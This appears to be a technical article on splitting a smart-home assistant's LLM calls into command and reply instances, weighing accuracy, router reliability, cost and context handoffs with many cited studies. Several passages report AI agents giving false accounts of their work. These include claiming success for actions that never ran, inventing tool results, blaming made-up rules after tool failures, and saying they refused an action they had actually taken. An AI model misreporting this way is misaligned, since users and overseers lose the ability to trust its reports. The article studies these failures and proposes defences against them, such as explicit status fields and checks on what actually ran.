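*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) calls this *false success*, an unsupported claim that an action or task succeeded. To prevent it, the application should wait until the command has run or failed, then put the result in the reply instance's prompt:

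```json
{
  "command": "set_temperature",
  "target": "nursery",
  "requested": 90,
  "status": "rejected",
  "reason": "above the nursery limit of 22",
  "current_setting": 21
}
```

Garcia and colleagues' robot assistant works this way. Its second model call receives the worker's message, the intended command, the result of the state check and the robot's current state. The researchers compared this split design with a combined call in eight setups: six models, two of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Averaged over five scenarios, the split design chose the right command more often in all eight setups, by 1 to 30 percentage points. Its replies also matched the robot's state more often, by 2 to 25 points.

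In the scenario with mistakes and out-of-order steps, where the check had the most to reject, replies improved in six setups and got worse in two. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of suitable replies rose from 71.4% to 100%. The experiment added the state check and the second call together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The new design took 2.5 to 6.3 seconds longer per turn in six setups, and about 39 and 45 seconds longer in the other two.

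Combined calls can also report false success. In Gurram's tests of 13 models, 0% to 42.5% of each model's runs ended with a made-up tool result although no tool had run. Most of these failures came from the surrounding software, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then accepted the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model's call never ran. Gurram recommends using built-in function calling, stopping generation after the tool call, or rejecting any answer that follows a call that hasn't run.

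Passing on a result helps only if the result makes the failure clear. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as bank balances with tools that always failed. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support or blamed a made-up rule or limitation. When the tool reported `status: error`, no replies were dishonest under the researchers' standard prompt. When it reported `status: ok` with an unusable value, the rate depended on what the value looked like:

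| What the tool returned with `status: ok` | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| Output cut off before the value | 3.5% |

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar gap across 1,920 trials with six models. The models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had no fault. Prompting them to check after each call didn't close the gap.

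Sethi and colleagues got better results with a more specific instruction, which required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87% overall. Ordinary software can also read that line and withhold the answer if the status is `FAILED`. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. These tests used lookups, not commands, but much the same problem arises when a reply instance receives an ambiguous result from a thermostat.

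The status itself can be wrong. The robotic hand that Kopowski and colleagues tested had no position sensor, so its software could not check whether the finger had moved to the requested angle. At least two requests produced the right target but not the expected movement. An executor should therefore distinguish "sent" from "confirmed", and read the thermostat again before reporting that the setting has changed. Partial results need their own status. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports uploading all five files when two of them failed.

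A record of what ran is also better evidence than the wording of the reply. In tasks with simulated personal apps, Advani found that false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. Typically, the agent had looked up information, changed nothing and then reported that it had finished. A detector based on the sequence of calls scored 0.95 at identifying these cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

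The opposite error also occurs. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, the models Liu and colleagues tested took the action and then told the user they had refused, so a user who believed them would have no reason to undo it.

For simple commands, the application can avoid both errors by using a template instead of a model to describe the outcome. Software fills in the template from the executor's record, producing a message such as "The nursery is still at 21. I can't set it above 22." The reply instance then only has to answer the user's question.

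## When splitting loses more than it gains

A second model call can make its own mistakes, and it takes time and money even when everything works. In some applications, these drawbacks matter more than the errors that splitting removes. A simple multiplication shows when splitting no longer improves accuracy.

### The break-even rule

With a router in front of two single-task instances, the user gets the right result only if the router picks the right one and that instance then does its job, so the two accuracies multiply:

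```text
splitting pays if   r × s > c

r = share of requests that the router sends to the right instance
s = accuracy of the instances on the requests they should receive
c = accuracy of the combined call on all requests
```

In an invented example, the combined call is right 92% of the time and the single-task instances are right 97% of the time. With a router that is 96% accurate, the split system is right 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.1% of the time, a gain of about one point. With a 94% accurate router, that falls to 91.2%, so the split makes the assistant worse. The split breaks even when the router's accuracy is c / s, which is 94.8% here.

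A one-point gain is also hard to confirm. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need nearly 9,000 test requests per design to detect the difference between 92% and 93.1%, though fewer would be enough if both designs handled the same requests.

Splitting may improve only the commands, while the router can misdirect any request. Suppose a combined call gets 95% of questions and 90% of commands right, and separate instances raise commands to 96% but leave questions at 95%. These figures are invented too. The fewer commands there are, the better the router has to be:

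| Share of requests that are commands | Combined call | Separate instances, perfect router | Router accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

The rule counts all mistakes equally. A developer might accept a few more unanswered questions in exchange for fewer wrong commands, and then a weaker router would be good enough.

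It also assumes that every misdirected request fails. If a share m of them still succeed, the left side becomes r × s + (1 − r) × m. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes a home assistant in which m is high. It runs a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a cheap computer. One call labels each command as direct, indirect or ambiguous. Direct commands go to a short prompt, and the others go to a prompt that makes the model reason briefly first. The labels are right only 75.6% of the time, which would limit the whole system to 75.6% accuracy if every wrong label made the command fail. But both prompts can produce any command for the house, so a wrong label generally slows the response and leaves the action correct.

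An instance that can only answer questions has no such fallback when it receives a command. Giving it an output that means "this is a command" and sends the request back to the other instance would raise m.

Router accuracy varies widely. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) compared a learned router with a single model that decided itself when to call a solver. Both used the same small model and solvers. The system with the router answered 98.3% of the problems correctly, and the single model answered 58.7%. Arithmetic, algebra and logic problems have a recognisable form, and the router sent all of them to the right solver.

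Requests in everyday language are harder to sort. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) asked three small models with no special training to choose where to send search queries. The best made a fully correct choice 30% of the time. In *Auto-SLURP* (2025), a test of personal assistants built from several model calls, the call that identifies the user's intent was the main source of failure.

### Delay and price

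Making two calls per message costs more than making one, even when no command is needed, and the developer has two prompts to maintain. Adding a device or renaming a field may require changing both prompts. After switching models, the developer needs to retest them separately and together.

Repeated context is often the largest cost of splitting. Suppose a combined call receives 3,000 tokens (1,000 for the device list, 1,800 for the earlier conversation and 200 for the latest message) and outputs 100. At invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, it costs $0.0035. Two calls that each receive all 3,000 tokens and output 50 cost $0.0065 in total, or 86% more.

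The developer can avoid most of that by giving the command instance only the device list and the message, and the reply instance only the conversation and the message. This brings the total to $0.0037. But without the conversation, the command instance may not be able to interpret a follow-up such as "do that, then".

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured the saving from merging several calls into one. In the mathematics test, for example, one call to GPT-4o-mini broke the problem into steps, a second solved it and a third checked the answer. The merged version did all three in labelled sections of a single output.

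| Test | Calls merged into one | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3 | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| Python programs | 3 | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 |
| Questions needing several facts | 4 | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 |

Merging roughly halved the tokens and the delay on average. The Python scores are weak evidence of quality, because the test checked only whether the programs had valid syntax.

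Li also says that merging can preserve a system's behaviour only if the calls can run one after another, share all their information and use the same model. A heating assistant that writes its reply after the thermostat has responded can't merge the two calls completely, because the thermostat's response doesn't exist when the first call runs.

The user waits for both calls in turn unless they can run in parallel. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) measured an average response time of about 5 seconds for three home assistants that use cloud models. At that speed, a second call that takes one second would lengthen the wait by about a fifth.

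An extra call can even save time if it avoids a longer one. Lim and colleagues cut delay by up to a factor of three compared with assistants that reason at length about every command. *AgentWeave* (2026) selects a few tools before the request reaches the model, which reduced input tokens by 62% and the model's delay by 51%. However, it kept every tool that the test had originally listed for a request in only 54% of cases, and the model can't call tools that were left out.

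The extra step does not have to generate text. The router in *Switchcraft* (2026) is a small classifier that chooses within milliseconds which model should make a tool call. A similar classifier could separate questions from commands. *Trail* (2026) breaks each smart-home request into several small decisions with fixed kinds of answer. Giving it memory of the conversation raised the average number of decisions per turn from 5.7 to 7.5, but the median delay rose only from 0.17 to 0.22 seconds on a workstation graphics card.

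### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

So far, the only benefit to set against the second call's drawbacks has been any accuracy it gains from having one job. In longer tasks, it can also start with a short context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this advantage against the information lost in a handoff. Like most research on the subject, the paper uses *agent* to mean a model working with its own context and instructions, so a single-task instance is a simple agent.

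In this model, a task is a chain of L steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. Each step adds text. If a single agent does every step, it keeps all of that text in context, and its chance of failing rises as the text grows. Alternatively, an agent can do one step, write a summary and pass it to a new agent. The new agent has much less to read, but the summary may omit something that agent needs.

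To add up the risks, Anchan and Sen convert each chance of failure into a loss:

```text
g = −ln(1 − chance of failure)

chance that the whole task succeeds = e^(−total of all losses)
```

For small risks the two are nearly equal, so a loss of 0.02 means a failure rate of about 2%.

Their example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose plausible values without measuring them:

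- The task description takes 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400.
- A summary takes 300 tokens.
- A step with c tokens of context has a loss of 0.002 + 0.000005c.
- Each handoff adds a loss of 0.02.

Adding these up over L steps gives:

```text
one agent for everything:   0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1)
a new agent for each step:  0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1)
```

The single agent's loss contains an L² term because longer tasks have more steps and each step comes with more text. The loss for the chain of new agents grows linearly. The single agent does better up to 21 steps, and the chain does better from 22 steps on.

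| Steps | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 96.1% | – |
| 20 | 57.1% | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

The last column shows that handing off after every step is wasteful here. Each handoff adds the same overhead however many steps follow it, so an agent should keep working until the overhead from its growing context outweighs that of a handoff. With these values, the best interval is four or five steps, and at 20 steps, handing off that often is already better than not splitting.

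If extra context did not raise the failure rate, the single agent would do at least as well as splitting at every length. So the better a model handles long contexts, the greater the length at which splitting starts to do better.

### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then gave real ledgers to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. A new agent took over every five transactions. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its ID, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note.

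The researchers found that one agent failed on 2.7% of steps with less than 2,000 tokens of context and on 71% with more than 36,000. In separate runs, they stopped an agent after twelve transactions and compared continuing the same conversation with starting a new one from a note. After allowing for the difference in context length, notes averaging 137 tokens lowered the chance of completing the next five transactions correctly by about 7%, notes of 183 tokens by about 4%, and notes of 255 tokens by 1 to 2%.

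From these measurements, the model predicted that splitting would do better on ledgers of 10 or more transactions, and splitting did do better at all three lengths tested. The table shows how often each system got the final balance exactly right over 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

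On a related measure that left out one kind of transaction, the predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the actual rates. This is good evidence that long contexts can make splitting worthwhile, but weaker evidence for the crossover. The shortest ledgers were twice as long as the predicted crossover, so no run tested whether a single agent does better below it. The crossover was estimated at 10 but could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27, and the researchers settled the details of their analysis after the runs finished.

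With 100 transactions, splitting also cut input from about 2 million tokens per ledger to about 200,000, because the single agent reread its growing history at every step. But with 20 transactions, the split system wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. Splitting can repeat context or avoid repeating it, depending on the length of the task.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on commands. The model solved arithmetic problems that came after irrelevant text, and an instruction at the very top told it to end with a line in a fixed format. Its arithmetic stayed about equally accurate up to 63,000 tokens, but the share of answers missing the required line rose from 0% with almost no added text to 5% at 8,000 tokens and 25.5% at 63,000. Of the 51 answers missing the line at 63,000 tokens, 47 had the right number, so a strict parser would have rejected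 47 correct answers.

Anchan and Sen suggest repeating the format instruction next to the question, although they didn't test this. It would add a few dozen tokens, far fewer than a second call would.

### One agent with the same budget

Several agents usually write more reasoning than one, and more reasoning often helps by itself. Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving a single agent and a multi-agent system the same limit on reasoning tokens, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested four models on questions that require connecting several facts. In one multi-agent design, a planner divided the question into steps, a series of agents worked through them, and a final call combined their results. In another, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers. The table gives average accuracy over the four models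 and two sets of questions.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Steps in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of only 100 tokens, the models produced no useful reasoning in any design. At higher limits, a single agent matched or beat the sequence, and debate caught up only when the limit was large.

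Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything the single agent can read, M the message it would pass on and Y the right answer. Since M comes entirely from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

```text
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I = the amount of information that one thing carries about another
```

A single agent with C could write M for itself and then use whatever method the second agent uses to get from M to an answer. Its best possible error rate is therefore no higher than the second agent's.

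The weak point is the phrase "best possible", which assumes that the model uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this assumption by damaging the text. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or a blank symbol, the sequence of agents did better than the single agent. When they instead deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent was still ahead at the heaviest level of damage. Anchan and Sen also assume that the model uses its context imperfectly, but they assume the problem gets worse as the task gets longer.

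The argument also requires that the second agent sees only M. If a heating assistant's reply instance also receives the original request, it has everything the first call had, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a loss. It may also have a thermostat reading, which the first call couldn't have passed on.

Loss between agents also appears in the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequence got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the right answer in the same way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequence got right.

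*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) points in the same direction with a wider comparison of 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. On average, they scored 3.2 percentage points lower than a single answer from one agent, and 4.2 points lower than a vote over several answers or another baseline with a matched budget. Multi-agent systems beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against the vote. The nine studies include the one by Tran and Kiela, so the average does not independently confirm their result. Many of the systems also have agents debate the same question, which is a different job from writing a reply and a command.

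### Tasks that come apart easily

Whether a split helps also depends on where the task divides. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a network in which each step is linked to the earlier steps it depends on. A link is a *bridge* if removing it would leave two unconnected parts. A bridge is a good place to split because little information has to pass between the two parts. If many links run between two parts, the second agent will keep needing information that only the first one has.

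The researchers compared a single agent with three existing methods for dividing tasks and with their own method, SAIGE, which creates a new agent only where it predicts a bridge. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
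| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Splitting lowered the scores on both programming tests and mostly raised them on the other two. Yuan and colleagues then found fewer bridges in the recorded runs of the programming tasks, where each step tends to depend on many earlier ones. They counted the bridges after seeing the scores, so this explanation for the lower scores needs to be tested on new kinds of task.

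Adding agents did not reliably help. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE scored 71.8 on everyday tasks with a limit of four agents and 64.0 with a limit of six. The four-agent score fell to 66.2 when agents could no longer look up each other's results as needed.

The price depended on whether the service charged more for input or output tokens. On research reports with GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE used 4% fewer input tokens than the single agent but almost three times as many output tokens.

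The largest gain from splitting comes from an otherwise sceptical study, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* by Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026). They wrote problems in which several investors trade shares, and the model has to work out from long price tables who could have reached a given profit first. In their hand-designed split, one agent turns the problem into a structured list, a second looks up the prices each investor needs, and a third calculates using only those prices. Ordinary Python code passes the data between them, handles all the investors in parallel and picks the winner.

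| System, all with GPT-5 | Correct | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote over five answers | 57.0% | $478 |
| Best automatically designed split | 63.0% | $910 |
| Split designed by the researchers | 96.5% | $555 |

The hand-designed split cost 16% more than the vote and nearly four times as much as a single answer. Software that designs its own splits did far worse on this task. On the study's other tests, such as science questions and code repair, it usually did worse than the vote and often cost several times as much.

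Splitting accounts for only part of the jump from 57.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also knew exactly how they had built the problems, and they moved the final comparison from the model into code that can't miscalculate. They didn't test a single agent with the same code, which would have shown how much the separate contexts contributed.

The model also has to be good enough at the individual steps. The same split raised the score of the open-weight gpt-oss-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 22.1% to 22.6%. GPT-4o kept making lookup and calculation mistakes even with a shorter context.

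### Two instances and a short conversation

A heating assistant with one model instance for commands and another for replies has only two steps, so its context barely grows between them. In the ledger example, one agent completes two steps 98.0% of the time and two agents 96.1%. If the handoff lost nothing, two agents would reach 98.1%, almost the same as one agent. Avoiding a long context is therefore no reason to split such an assistant. Any gain must come from something else, such as less interference between the tasks or a reply that reflects what the executor did.

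The handoff loss in the ledger example doesn't directly apply here either. A ledger agent has to predict which past transactions its successor will need, but a command instance can pass on its complete command and the executor's result, much as MAKER passed on the full position of the disks. In the request about the baby's room, the only intermediate judgement to pass on is that 25 degrees is too warm, which fits in a single field.

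The equal-budget comparisons apply even less to the heating assistant, because each of its instances produces something the user needs. In those tests, all the agents work towards one answer, so an agent that adds nothing wastes part of the budget.

Home conversations can be long, though. By default, Home Assistant allows a small local model 8,192 tokens, which is close to the length at which gpt-oss-20b began to leave out the required line. A developer who sees this error could first shorten the device list or move the format instruction, and split the call only if the errors continue.

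A developer who splits the application can avoid making two calls for every message. The first call can answer the user and add a short marker if the message also needs a command. The application then makes the second call only when the marker is present. If 30% of messages need a command, the assistant makes an average of 1.3 calls per message instead of 2. Because the first call now does the routing, the break-even rule applies to how reliably it writes the marker.
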